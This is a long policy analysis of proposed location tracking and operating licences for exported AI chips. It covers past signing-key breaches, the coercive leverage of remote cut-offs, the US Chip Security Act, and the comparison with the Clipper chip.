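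De Tomas Colatin's *DigiNotar (2011)* explains that browser makers had to reject every certificate DigiNotar had issued because nobody could list all the rogue ones. These included certificates for Dutch government services, so Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands for about a week, at the government's request, to let officials get replacements. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September. If a chip authoriser collapsed like this, owners whose chips had only its key wired in could not switch to a competitor, as websites could by buying new certificates.

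In April 2026, an intruder obtained certificates from DigiCert, a much larger American certificate authority. According to SANS (2026), the intruder contacted DigiCert's support team by chat and sent malware disguised as a customer's screenshot. Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* (2026) reported that the intruder then used a support tool to read the codes customers need to collect approved certificates. The intruder obtained 27 code-signing certificates this way, without needing DigiCert's own signing keys, and criminals used some of them to sign malware.

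DigiCert contained one infected machine within a day but missed a second for almost two weeks, and found it with the help of an outside researcher who had reported the misuse. It revoked 60 certificates, including 33 as a precaution. Microsoft's Defender security software recently mistook genuine DigiCert root certificates for malware and deleted them from some Windows computers. Microsoft corrected the error with an update, but a chip that permanently retired a root key by mistake could not get it back.

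Nvidia has already lost signing certificates, though there are no reports of it losing any for chip firmware. In February 2022 the extortion group Lapsus$ stole company files and leaked two certificates for signing Windows software, along with their private keys. Nvidia discovered the intrusion that month, and criminals were signing malware with the certificates within days of the leak. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them under an exception for old software. Revoking them would also have blocked genuine Nvidia drivers. Among other things, the group demanded that Nvidia remove a limit on cryptocurrency mining from its gaming cards, so controls on chips have already been a motive for extortion.

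### How likely is the loss of a better-guarded key?

These cases show that large, experienced security companies can lose keys or control over what they sign. They cannot be used to estimate how often an AI chip root key would be lost or stolen, because nobody knows how many comparable keys have stayed safe or how many thefts have gone undiscovered. A thief who used a stolen licence key only on smuggled chips would have good reason to keep the theft secret, unlike a gang that publishes files to embarrass its victim.

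Most of the lost keys were also easier to reach than a well-kept root key would be. RSA's seeds were on a server that intruders could reach over the company network, and computer makers left private keys among their source code and update files. A manufacturer that keeps its root key offline and uses it only a few times a year can avoid those mistakes. ICANN's system for protecting domain names has used a closely guarded root key since 2010 without any known theft. But a licence key that signs thousands of times a second has to be on working machines, as DigiNotar's keys were, so the evidence is more worrying for licence keys than for root keys.

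An AI chip key would also attract more capable thieves than most of these companies faced. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that industry investigators link Storm-0558 to the 2011 RSA theft and to a 2009 campaign against Google and more than two dozen other companies. If they are right, one state-linked group has been pursuing such secrets for well over a decade. Careful storage makes theft harder, but we can't estimate by how much from past cases. A manufacturer that hardwires a key cannot undo its theft, so it has to decide before production whether it can accept that risk.

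## Cutting off chips as a means of coercion

Even if nobody steals a licence key, the authoriser that lawfully holds it can refuse to sign renewals. An owner who depends on renewals would then have to do without the chips or give the authoriser what it wants. The threat works only if the owner relies on chips that need renewal, cannot replace them quickly, and believes that renewal would be refused. The authoriser, or a government that can give it orders, must also be able to refuse.

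No AI chip in use today needs an operating licence, so one condition for this kind of coercion is not yet met. Most countries, however, already lack a substitute. Nvidia's competitors AMD and Google are also American, so switching to them would not put a buyer beyond the US government's reach. Huawei sells an alternative, but its customers would depend on China instead. Europe is aiming for a 20 per cent share of world chip manufacturing by 2030, but Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* cites an estimate that it will reach 11.7 per cent. That estimate covers chips of every kind, most of them much simpler than an AI chip.

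### Weaponised interdependence

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how states gain this kind of leverage without planning to. Businesses tend to gather around a few hubs, because a service becomes cheaper or more useful as more people join it. Most banks, for example, send each other payment instructions through one organisation, SWIFT. Once everyone depends on a hub, a state with legal authority over it can use it against others.

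It can do so in two ways. The "panopticon effect" is the ability to gather information from what passes through the hub. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards could watch every inmate. The "chokepoint effect" is the ability to shut others out of the hub or penalise them for using it.

To exploit a hub it controls, a state also needs laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. The United States and its allies had these for financial messaging and could use both effects, as long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could collect data through American companies, but it had no institution that could make those companies cut another country off. Several administrations also thought an open internet served American interests better.

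AI chips now resemble the internet in this respect. Fleet Intelligence lets Nvidia, and potentially the US government, monitor foreign data centres, but no agency can stop a chip that a customer has already installed. A licensing law would create an institution with that power. Sastry and colleagues describe a system in which a regulator periodically renews each chip's licence and the chip's producer handles the administration. To stop a chip, the regulator would only need to tell the producer to refuse its renewal.

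The Chip Security Act could be a step towards this, although its first requirement covers only a chip's location. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, the draft bill would also require the Commerce and Defense departments to assess further mechanisms, which could include slowing chips down. The government could make these compulsory within two years. The draft prohibits features that disable a chip without due process, so the law's leverage would depend on what counted as due process for a foreign owner.

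### How quickly a refusal would take effect

Suppose a country has 100,000 chips built to Petrie's 2025 design, with seven-day licences that their owners renew evenly across the week. If the authoriser starts refusing every renewal, about 14,300 chips stop each day, and all of them have stopped by the end of the week. With ninety-day licences, only about 1,100 would stop each day.

| Days since the cut-off | Chips still running, seven-day licences | Chips still running, ninety-day licences |
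|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 85,700 | 98,900 |
| 3 | 57,100 | 96,700 |
| 7 | 0 | 92,200 |
| 30 | 0 | 66,700 |
| 90 | 0 | 0 |

These figures assume that no chip loses power. A chip that did would stop working immediately, because its allowance resets to zero. This matters more with ninety-day licences, because the chips have more time to lose power. If 1 per cent of the chips restarted each day for repairs or updates, about 49,000 would still be running after 30 days, instead of 66,700.

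A cutoff would disrupt a large training run sooner than the table suggests. With seven-day licences a chip would stop about every six seconds, and one stopped chip can halt a run that uses all of them. The operator would do best to move the run to the 50,000 chips whose licences expire last, which could work together for three and a half days. That equals 1.75 days of work by the whole fleet, enough to finish only a run that was almost complete.

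Ninety-day licences would let half the chips work together for 45 days, doing as much work as the whole fleet does in 22.5 days. An owner 40 days into a 60-day run could therefore finish it on half the chips, if the smaller group were as efficient per chip.

Owners could gain some time in other ways. Petrie's allowance counts operations, so a "seven-day" licence covers seven days at full load, or fourteen at half load. An owner could therefore keep essential services running for longer by pausing other work. If the authoriser allowed early renewals, an owner could also top up every chip daily, and the whole fleet would then run for about six days after a refusal.

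Longer licences give a buyer more time to negotiate, go to court or look for other chips. They also let a smuggled chip run for longer after the authoriser has stopped approving it, so a regulator worried about smuggling would prefer short ones. The regulator could also change the length later. Cutting a country's licences from ninety days to seven would warn the country without stopping any of its chips.

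*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that authorities could approve or deny renewals according to current risk levels, legal status or compliance with safety rules. A refusal based on "current risk levels" would be much harder to dispute than one based on a clear rule, because an owner can check whether it has complied with the rule. A government could therefore cite risk levels to justify a refusal that was really about trade.

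### What export controls can already do

The United States can already pressure other countries by withholding technology. In April 2018 it banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telephone equipment, after finding that ZTE had broken an earlier settlement over illegal exports. ZTE halted its main operations within about a month. The government lifted the ban in July, after ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion and replace its board.

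ZTE was vulnerable because its factories needed a constant supply of American parts. A data centre needs far fewer deliveries to keep working, so ordinary export controls affect it more slowly.

| What the seller or its government withholds | Effect on chips already installed | When the buyer feels it |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | None, but the fleet stops growing | Over months |
| Spare parts and repairs | Broken chips stay broken | Over months or years |
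| Software updates | Known faults and security holes remain | Gradually, or when an attacker exploits one |
| Operating licences | The chips stop | When the allowance runs out or at the next restart |

Withholding new chips is a serious threat in a fast-moving field. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If the world's stock of computing power grows at the same rate, a country that can buy no more chips will see its share halve in that time. Nvidia itself also has some of this leverage. In November 2026 it announced measures that include limits on the types and quantities of chips it exports to foreign countries, and CBS News reported that it will adjust these limits over time.

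A ban on spare parts would take longer to have an effect. Meta attributed 220 interruptions to faulty chips or their memory during a reported 54 days of training its Llama 3 models. Even if each of those faults had destroyed one of the roughly 16,000 chips, Meta would have lost chips at a rate of about 9 per cent a year. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 chips would lose about 25 a day. Refusing to renew seven-day licences would stop more than 500 times as many chips a day.

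Buyers can also find ways round a ban on parts. In 2022 Western sanctions cut off parts and official support for hundreds of Airbus and Boeing aircraft in Russia. Russian airlines kept most of them flying by stripping parts from other aircraft and buying through third countries. Licences would be harder to smuggle than parts, because the buyer would need a stolen licence key or a licensed owner willing to pass off the buyer's requests as its own.

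Export controls therefore mostly let a government threaten a buyer's future purchases, while operating licences would also let it threaten chips that the buyer has already paid for and installed. If the government cut off the 100,000 chips in the example, which cost $2.5 billion at the earlier assumed price of $25,000 each, their owners would be unable to use them after a week.

Supporters of licensing reasonably answer that a government able to stop a misused chip might approve sales it now blocks. Some countries would then get chips they cannot currently buy, though they would be less certain of being able to keep using them.

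A government could also use licences against its own citizens. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a design in which each chip needs a licence from the government of the country where it is meant to be used. Under this design, the seller's government could not stop a foreign data centre by refusing a licence. But the local government would gain substantial power over individual users. It could, for instance, threaten to cut off the chips of a company that published unwelcome news.

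### Cut-offs imposed through Microsoft

Two cases from 2025 show what can happen when a foreign organisation relies on an American company for a service it needs every day.

In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions on the International Criminal Court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The sanctions covered the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft denied that it had ceased or suspended its services to the court, and said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official.

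In both accounts, Khan lost the service after his name went on a sanctions list, but it is unclear who disconnected him. American companies risk penalties if they serve someone on the list, so Microsoft had a strong legal reason to act, and the US government did not need to break into anything or ask for a special favour. A company that administered chip licences would be in the same position if one of its customers were put on the list.

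The second case involved Nayara Energy, which runs one of India's largest oil refineries. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns about 49 per cent of Nayara. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, and four days later Microsoft suspended the company's email and other services.

Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court. It said that Microsoft had acted without notice and on its own interpretation of the European rules, that Nayara had paid for its licences, and that neither American nor Indian law required a suspension. Microsoft restored the services on 30 July, saying it was committed to its customers in India and was discussing with the EU how to keep the services running.

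Nayara's experience shows that a vendor may cut off a customer out of legal caution, even without the approval of the customer's government. Nayara got its services back after eight days, which is quick for a dispute involving a court and two governments, but if it had depended on chips with seven-day licences, all of them would have stopped by then.

Both incidents are better evidence that a government can cut off foreign users through a vendor than that it can change their behaviour by doing so. Neither was a clear attempt to extort something from Microsoft's customer. The US did want the court to drop its cases against Israelis, but the loss of an email account was only one of the sanctions' many effects. The EU was trying to reduce Russia's oil income.

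### ASML's reported off-switch

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. According to Kellerman, one machine costs up to $380 million. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that ASML and its customer TSMC had ways to disable the machines in Taiwan if China invaded. ASML had reportedly assured Dutch officials that it could disable them remotely. Both companies declined to comment.

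Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had told CNN something similar in 2022, without mentioning an off-switch. He said an invader could not operate the company's factories because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States.

If the report is right, ASML can already stop some of the world's most valuable machines after selling them. The reported purpose is to make Taiwan's factories worthless to an invader, and TSMC seems to have accepted this. But an order to stop the machines would work in a trade dispute as well as in an invasion, so TSMC relies on ASML and the Dutch government to use the power only for the agreed purpose.

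### Newag and a vendor's own interests

A vendor might also use a hidden lock to make money. In 2022 several trains built by the Polish manufacturer Newag would not start after maintenance by SPS, an independent workshop that had won the contract over Newag. SPS hired Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers, to examine the trains' software.

In December 2023 the researchers reported finding code that disabled trains under certain conditions. In some versions, a train would lock after standing still for a set number of days, as it might during a long repair. Other versions contained the map coordinates of workshops belonging to Newag's competitors. The researchers also found an undocumented sequence of button presses in the driver's cab that unlocked a train.

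Newag denied putting any such locks in its software. It said its competitors were running a smear campaign, suggested that someone else might have altered the software, and sued SPS and the researchers.

If the researchers are right, the locks worked as commercial pressure without Newag ever making an open threat. A railway whose trains failed at an independent workshop would probably conclude that only the manufacturer could repair them. A chip vendor that issued operating licences could similarly let renewals fail more often for customers who used another company's repair service. Sastry and colleagues note that chip producers could use remote enforcement to police their terms of service automatically. This could stop genuine breaches, but the vendor writes those terms and can change them to its own advantage.

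### Why a seller might never use the threat

The main argument against vendors using chip cutoffs for coercion is that it would ruin their own business. If Nvidia cut off one country's chips to win a concession, every other customer would learn of it and look for another supplier. Suppose a vendor expects to make $1 billion a year in profit from a country for ten years. If a threat won the vendor $3 billion but drove the country away, the vendor would lose $10 billion in expected profit, plus the profit from any other customers who left.

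Buyers may react even to the possibility of a cut-off. CSIS reports that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or dropped plans to buy the American F-35 fighter, partly because they feared US control through its software. Rising costs and a wish for independence also played a part. Kellerman says the aircraft has no kill switch, although it depends on maintenance, updates and intelligence data that the US could withhold. Similarly, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported in October 2025 that the International Criminal Court would replace Microsoft's office software with an open-source alternative from Germany.

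A government also has reasons for restraint. Farrell and Newman argue that the more a state exploits its hubs, the more others will try to do without them. They cite the ban on ZTE, which appears to have led China to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. Ansari describes a game-theoretic model in which overly strict export controls speed up a rival's own innovation. Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations warns that overusing such leverage could erode the foundations of American power, according to Small Wars Journal's *Economic War Comes of Age* (2026). A country that stopped buying American chips would also stop sending telemetry, so the US would lose information about it as well as influence over it.

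Other countries can retaliate. Farrell writes in *The Weaponized World Economy* that the United States must now defend its interests against powers with chokepoints of their own. In May 2025, for example, the US restricted sales of chip-design software to China during a dispute in which China was limiting exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need. The US lifted the restriction in July after the two sides reached a deal. The Netherlands could threaten to withhold ASML's machines, which are needed to make Nvidia's most advanced chips.

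Operating licences might never become common enough to be useful for coercion. Ansari expects importing countries to resist remote disablement because it would give chip-producing states "asymmetric geopolitical leverage". He thinks engineers could probably develop it, but considers it politically speculative. He contrasts remote disablement with nuclear inspection, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency works with each state's consent and cannot switch off a reactor from abroad.

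This argument is strong for a vendor that wants to keep selling chips in peacetime, but weaker for a government, which doesn't bear most of the vendor's losses. In April 2025 the US began to require a licence for exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion on stock and orders it could no longer use. The government reversed the policy that summer, but it had already shown that it would accept large losses for an American company in order to slow China's AI industry, a benefit that wouldn't have appeared in Nvidia's accounts.

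Coercion also brings its benefits sooner than its harms. A buyer under pressure might have a week to decide whether to give in, but would need far longer to stop relying on the vendor. CSIS says that designing a leading AI chip costs more than $500 million and that major design changes take two to three years. A president could therefore win the concession now and leave a successor to deal with the lost influence. Small countries would have the least protection, since the vendor would hardly miss their orders and larger customers might believe the same thing would never happen to them.

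In a crisis, the vendor has less future business to protect. If the vendor in the earlier example expects war to end all its sales to the country in a month, it has only about $80 million of profit left to lose. This makes the threat more credible, but not necessarily more effective. A buyer will give in only if it believes its chips will keep running afterwards, and a country on the brink of war with the authoriser's government has little reason to believe that. The authoriser's government might then stop the chips without making a threat, to weaken its opponent.

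## The dispute over whether chip tracking is a backdoor

The Chip Security Act, the chip control bill closest to becoming law in the United States, deals with where exported chips are, not whether they may run. Nvidia and the Chinese government have nonetheless responded to calls for tracking by warning of backdoors and kill switches. Supporters reply that checking a chip's location gives nobody access to it. The two sides are often arguing about different things, since supporters are describing what the bill requires and critics are describing what it might lead to.

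### The bill and Beijing's questions about the H20

Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the bill on 8 May 2025 (U.S. Congress, *S. 1705*, 2025). Republican Bill Huizenga introduced the House version a week later with Democrat Bill Foster and six others. The bill would give the government 180 days from enactment to require location verification on exported AI chips. Companies would have to tell BIS if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place or that someone had tampered with its tracking.

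One clause in the original version of U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) went further, ordering a study of ways to check a chip's workload and to change how illicitly acquired chips function. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* interpreted changing how chips function to mean slowing them down or fitting a kill switch. The clause did not require such changes, but critics who mentioned kill switches in 2025 had some basis for doing so.

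The White House's AI Action Plan, released in July, called for exploring location verification. Eight days later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, which Nvidia had designed to sell in China within American export limits. The regulator said serious security problems with Nvidia's chips had been revealed. It added that US lawmakers wanted tracking in exported chips, and that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It told Nvidia to explain the risk of backdoors in the H20 and to submit supporting documents.

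The regulator published no code, test results or example of a compromised chip, and it didn't name the experts. It was right about the lawmakers, but their bill had not passed and could not have affected chips already in China. Its claim that the technology was mature was half right at best. Engineers had demonstrated location checks on the H100, which is closely related to the H20, but the assessment that Ansari cites found no working prototype of an on-chip control mechanism. The regulator is not known to have published any findings since.

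Beijing has a better argument that does not require a hidden feature. Chinese data centres run firmware that only an American company can sign, the US government can give that company orders, and American politicians openly discuss tracking and stopping chips. A government could reasonably decide on those grounds alone to keep such chips out of its ministries and banks. The United States restricted Huawei's telephone equipment on similar reasoning, without publishing proof of a backdoor. But this argument applies to almost any foreign chip, so it is not evidence that anything was wrong with the H20, and Beijing also has an interest in promoting China's own chipmakers.

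### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia denied the allegation at once. On 5 August it published its post on backdoors and kill switches, which was aimed at "pundits and policymakers" in Washington as well as customers in China. The post's main technical argument is that a kill switch creates a single point of failure, whereas good security uses several layers of protection so that one failure can't compromise a whole system. Nvidia likens a chip that has a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

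The post never mentions the Chip Security Act or location verification. It criticizes built-in controls that can disable a chip without the user's knowledge and consent, but the bill did not require such controls. Transformer suggests that Nvidia sees tracking and backdoors as the same commercial problem, because either could make foreign customers distrust its products.

Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper chip, which it calls a policy and technical failure.

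### How the Clipper chip worked

The US government announced Clipper in April 1993 as a chip for encrypting telephone calls. It used key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of a secret key for others to use under set conditions. Each chip had its own key, which the government split into two parts. The National Institute of Standards and Technology held one part and a Treasury office held the other. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could ask for both.

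Each chip sent a 128-bit block, called the Law Enforcement Access Field, at the start of a call so that the police could find the right key. The field contained the chip's serial number (32 bits), the key for that call (80 bits, encrypted with the chip's own key) and a checksum (16 bits). The chip encrypted the whole field with a key that all Clipper chips shared. An investigator would use the shared key to read the serial number, then collect the two parts of that chip's key and combine them to decrypt the call's key.

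To prevent users from avoiding surveillance by sending a false field, the receiving chip would not decrypt the call unless the checksum was correct.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that this check was too weak. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could generate random fields and test them on a chip until one passed. The receiving chip would accept that field, even though it contained nothing useful to the police. Blaze tried this on a prototype card that used the same escrow scheme. Each test took about 38 milliseconds, so finding a false field took about 42 minutes on average. That was too slow for most telephone calls but practical for files and email.

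Clipper attracted few buyers outside the government, and by 1996 the government had largely given up on it. Privacy campaigners and technology companies had opposed it from the start, and foreign customers had little reason to buy a device when American agencies held its keys.

### Where the comparison holds

Nvidia's post says that researchers found flaws that could let "malicious parties" tamper with Clipper's software. The flaw Blaze found let users keep the government's strong encryption without letting the government listen in, but it did not let outsiders listen to anyone's calls. The closest equivalent in chip tracking would be a smuggler forging a location reply. That is a reason to doubt that tracking will work, but not evidence that it would expose lawful owners to attack.

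Clipper is a better warning about operating licences. Its escrow agents held the chips' keys in two parts for the state, and a thief who obtained both parts could have listened to calls on every chip whose keys were held. A licensing authority would also hold a central secret for the state. A thief could use it to unlock smuggled chips, and destroying it could shut down lawful ones.

Location verification does not need such a secret. A server that times a chip's reply does not decrypt the owner's data and cannot stop the chip. Someone who stole a key that certifies chip identities could use it to fake locations, but not to read the data in a training run.

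CAIS Action Fund is the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco. Its paper *The Chip Security Act* makes much the same distinction, and adds that Clipper needed new hardware while location checks need only a software update. It also says Clipper was a classified programme with secret algorithms, which is only partly true. Clipper's encryption method was secret, but the government announced the chip and its escrow system publicly.

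CAIS Action Fund defines a backdoor as hidden, undocumented access, which would exclude any tracking that a public law requires. Yet it also calls Clipper's escrow system a backdoor, although the government had disclosed it. If a disclosed system can be a backdoor, disclosure does not settle whether chip tracking is one. It is more useful to ask what a mechanism lets someone do without the owner's agreement. By that test, a timed reply allows much less than Clipper did.

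### From a House committee to the defence bill

On 20 March 2026, Cotton and Huizenga asked the commerce secretary to begin carrying out parts of the bill without waiting for Congress, in a letter that listed recent smuggling cases (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Before the vote, FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, had described a version with a rule limiting how officials could interpret its requirements.

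Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress nearly always passes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), the House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, a week after the Senate failed to open debate on its own. According to *Tech* (2026), a news report reposted by Senator Jim Banks' office, Senate leaders planned to include the Chip Security Act, along with two bills restricting sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

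The plan gained support in November, when Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed came under scrutiny. The Trump administration had discussed the three bills with lawmakers but had not endorsed them, The Korea Times reported. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval supporters needed to include the bills in the final package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the text, and both houses still had to vote on it. Eastland's sources said the bills had changed very little in the final negotiations.

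### What the bill says about kill switches

The Act's text is weaker than CAIS Action Fund's claim that it "explicitly forbids" kill switches. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the version of the Act offered for the House defence bill in June, provides that nothing in it may be "construed to direct" the commerce secretary to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functions. Its examples are a kill switch and geofencing, which makes a chip work only in permitted places. The same rule covers anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity.

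The Act therefore does not order the secretary to require a kill switch, but it does not ban one either. The secretary might still try to require one under other export control powers, which the rule leaves intact. CSIS described an earlier draft that prohibited disabling a chip without due process, but the June text has no such clause.

| | Bill as introduced, May 2025 | Huizenga's text, June 2026 |
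|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment, following a report to Congress |
| Ways to comply | Location verification, by a method left open | Timed replies, site audits, company attestations or other convincing proof |
| What the later study covers | Includes checking workloads and changing the function of illicitly acquired chips | Includes preventing tampering and "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" |

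The study clause gives the Commerce Department more scope to require a kill switch than the rule might suggest. Within two years of enactment, and annually for the next three years, the department must consider improvements to the first mechanisms. The June text no longer mentions changing how chips function, but the department can examine any method it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, and an operating licence is such a method. The secretary may then make an improvement compulsory for chips later exported or transferred abroad.

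A determined secretary could argue that the two clauses together permit a kill switch, because the rule covers only what the Act does not *direct*, and the power to require improvements is optional. A court might well disagree, since Congress named kill switches as something it was not asking for. Congress could remove the doubt by writing that the secretary "shall not require" them.

If the Act became law at the end of 2026, the first study would be due by the end of 2028, and the secretary would have up to two more years to impose any improvements. The study must consider how each method would affect performance, how easily someone could tamper with it and whether it could introduce new vulnerabilities. The secretary must also prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks. These conditions are sensible, but the assessment that precedes the first location requirement has no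 equivalent instruction to look for new vulnerabilities. It must, however, draw on the advice of security and privacy experts.

### Untested technology and foreign trust

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling it new, untested and possibly unworkable, according to Infobae. In July 2025, it had joined other trade groups in asking for a full review of feasibility and technical standards before Congress legislated.

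A demonstration on a few H100s does not show how tracking would perform across an industry. If two million exported chips reported daily and one in a thousand failed to answer because of a network fault or a repair, companies would have 2,000 false alarms to investigate every day. The June text allows companies reasonable time to check or repair a mechanism before they report a failure, but nobody knows how many failures there would be.

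The claim that tracking is infeasible has become harder to defend. According to Infobae, Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said privately that the company could track its chips, but had never put this in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed his account. CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop". Nvidia has since required neoclouds outside the United States to install tracking software, before any law obliged it to. The June text also meets several of the industry's other demands by including a year of preparation, alternatives for air-gapped sites and a promise not to require hardware changes for location checks.

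The industry's argument about trust is stronger. The Act would apply only to chips abroad, and the secretary could set different requirements for different regions and companies. A buyer in Jakarta would know that the US government required a tracking system on exported chips but not on those in American data centres. The buyer might accept the location checks but still worry about what a later update would add. If enough buyers turned to Huawei for this reason, the Act would defeat its own purpose.

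### The case for narrow tracking

CAIS Action Fund replies that broad export bans also drive customers away. Like O'Gara and colleagues, it hopes that reliable location checks would make some of these bans unnecessary. The June text partly supports this hope. It calls for the Commerce Department to recommend looser rules for chips with security mechanisms, but does not require the department to adopt them.

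The sponsors' case rests mainly on the scale of smuggling. CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024. In their letter, Cotton and Huizenga note that Megaspeed imported more than $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, and quote a senior Commerce Department official who feared that the cases his department caught were "just the tip of the iceberg". Nvidia disputes this. It told MIT Technology Review in October that the known diversion was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had. The sponsors accept that no tool is foolproof, but reasonably argue that inspectors who look for labels and serial numbers are easy to deceive.

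Tracking would also be cheap, at least in equipment. Transformer cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. CAIS Action Fund says the method could locate a chip to within about 50 miles. To prove that a chip was that close, a server would have to receive the chip's reply within 0.8 milliseconds, given the speed of light in fibre. That is demanding for an ordinary network, but officials do not need that precision to rule out most of China.

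Some of CAIS Action Fund's reassurances go too far. It says that location data would stay with companies unless they found evidence of diversion or tampering. But the June text lets the commerce secretary keep a record of each exported chip, including its location and current user, and require companies to supply that information. CAIS Action Fund also quotes Nvidia as saying that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors", but leaves out the word "optional", which comes directly before that passage in Nvidia's post. A user who must run tracking software does not control it in the way Nvidia meant.

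### Foster's plan and the slippery slope

Opponents of tracking sometimes argue that a small control will lead to a larger one. Foster, one of the Act's sponsors, has given them some support. He plans to introduce a bill next year to require operating licences, which shows that he regards location tracking as insufficient. His party will control the House from January, so the bill will have a better chance of a hearing.

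Tracking could make licensing easier to introduce. An authoriser needs to know which chips exist, who owns them and how to reach them, and the Act would help the government build such a record. If officials located a smuggled chip in China and could do nothing about it, supporters of licensing could also cite the case as a reason for an off-switch.

However, manufacturers would still have to add a licence check to their firmware or silicon, because tracking does not include one. Foster needs a second bill because this one would not require them to add it. The bill has also moved away from his aim since 2025, dropping the reference to changing how illicitly acquired chips function and adding the rule about kill switches. The unanimous committee vote is not evidence that its members would support licensing.

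Foster's plan shows that the concern is realistic, but opponents would have a chance to defeat it in Congress. They would have less chance to stop a commerce secretary who used the study clause to impose something similar. The Act could prevent that by clearly banning kill switches while still allowing location checks, though a future Congress could repeal the ban.

### What suspicion did to Chinese purchases

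Chinese purchases of Nvidia's data-centre chips have collapsed since early 2025 for three overlapping reasons. The United States has restricted what Nvidia may sell, China has promoted its own chips, and Chinese officials have warned that American chips may be unsafe.

Nvidia's sales of H20 chips to China first stopped because of American export limits. Nvidia sold about $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, the month the US began to require a licence for them. Sales to China should have recovered after Washington reversed its policy that summer, but Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s from August to October, roughly 1 per cent of the earlier figure.

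The best evidence that suspicion affected orders comes from that quarter. The regulator had just questioned Nvidia, and Bloomberg reported in August that Chinese authorities were urging companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, attributed the lack of large orders to geopolitical issues and growing competition in China, but did not single out fears of a backdoor.

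Industrial policy explains at least part of the change. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the same regulator had told leading technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. Officials had reportedly concluded that Chinese processors were now as good as the Nvidia chips the US allowed China to buy. In November Reuters reported that China had told new data centres with state funding to use only domestic AI chips. A government that wanted to build up Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers would have taken much the same steps even if nobody had raised concerns about backdoors.

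Chinese companies seem to have been less worried than their government. Washington agreed in December 2025 to allow sales of the more powerful H200. By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Approvals are not purchases, and none of the chips had shipped by then, but they suggest that large companies were still interested. Buyers also kept paying for smuggled chips that Nvidia would not support.

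By August 2026 Nvidia's revenue from Chinese data centres was close to zero, The Standard reported. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips to the region in the three months to October, according to Eastland, but it has stopped selling the H200 there. The defence package would also ban sales of more advanced chips to China for at least 18 months. With so few chips for sale, sales figures can no longer show how many Chinese buyers would refuse them out of fear.

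## Technical safeguards against misuse of the control channels

The wording of a law can limit what officials may require, but it won't stop a thief, a dishonest employee or a government acting in secret. Engineers have proposed safeguards that would limit what any of them could do with a control channel. Each protects against only some abuses, and several make others easier. For example, a key that is very hard to steal is often easier to lose or block.

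### Hardware security modules

A hardware security module (HSM) is a hardened device that stores a secret key and uses it to sign data without releasing it. Banks and certificate authorities have used HSMs for decades, and Petrie recommends them to protect the licence key from theft and deletion. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) found four devices on sale, from IBM and Private Machines, that had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for this equipment. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although an older IBM model was broken. According to the paper, a state could probably defeat even the best protective enclosures.

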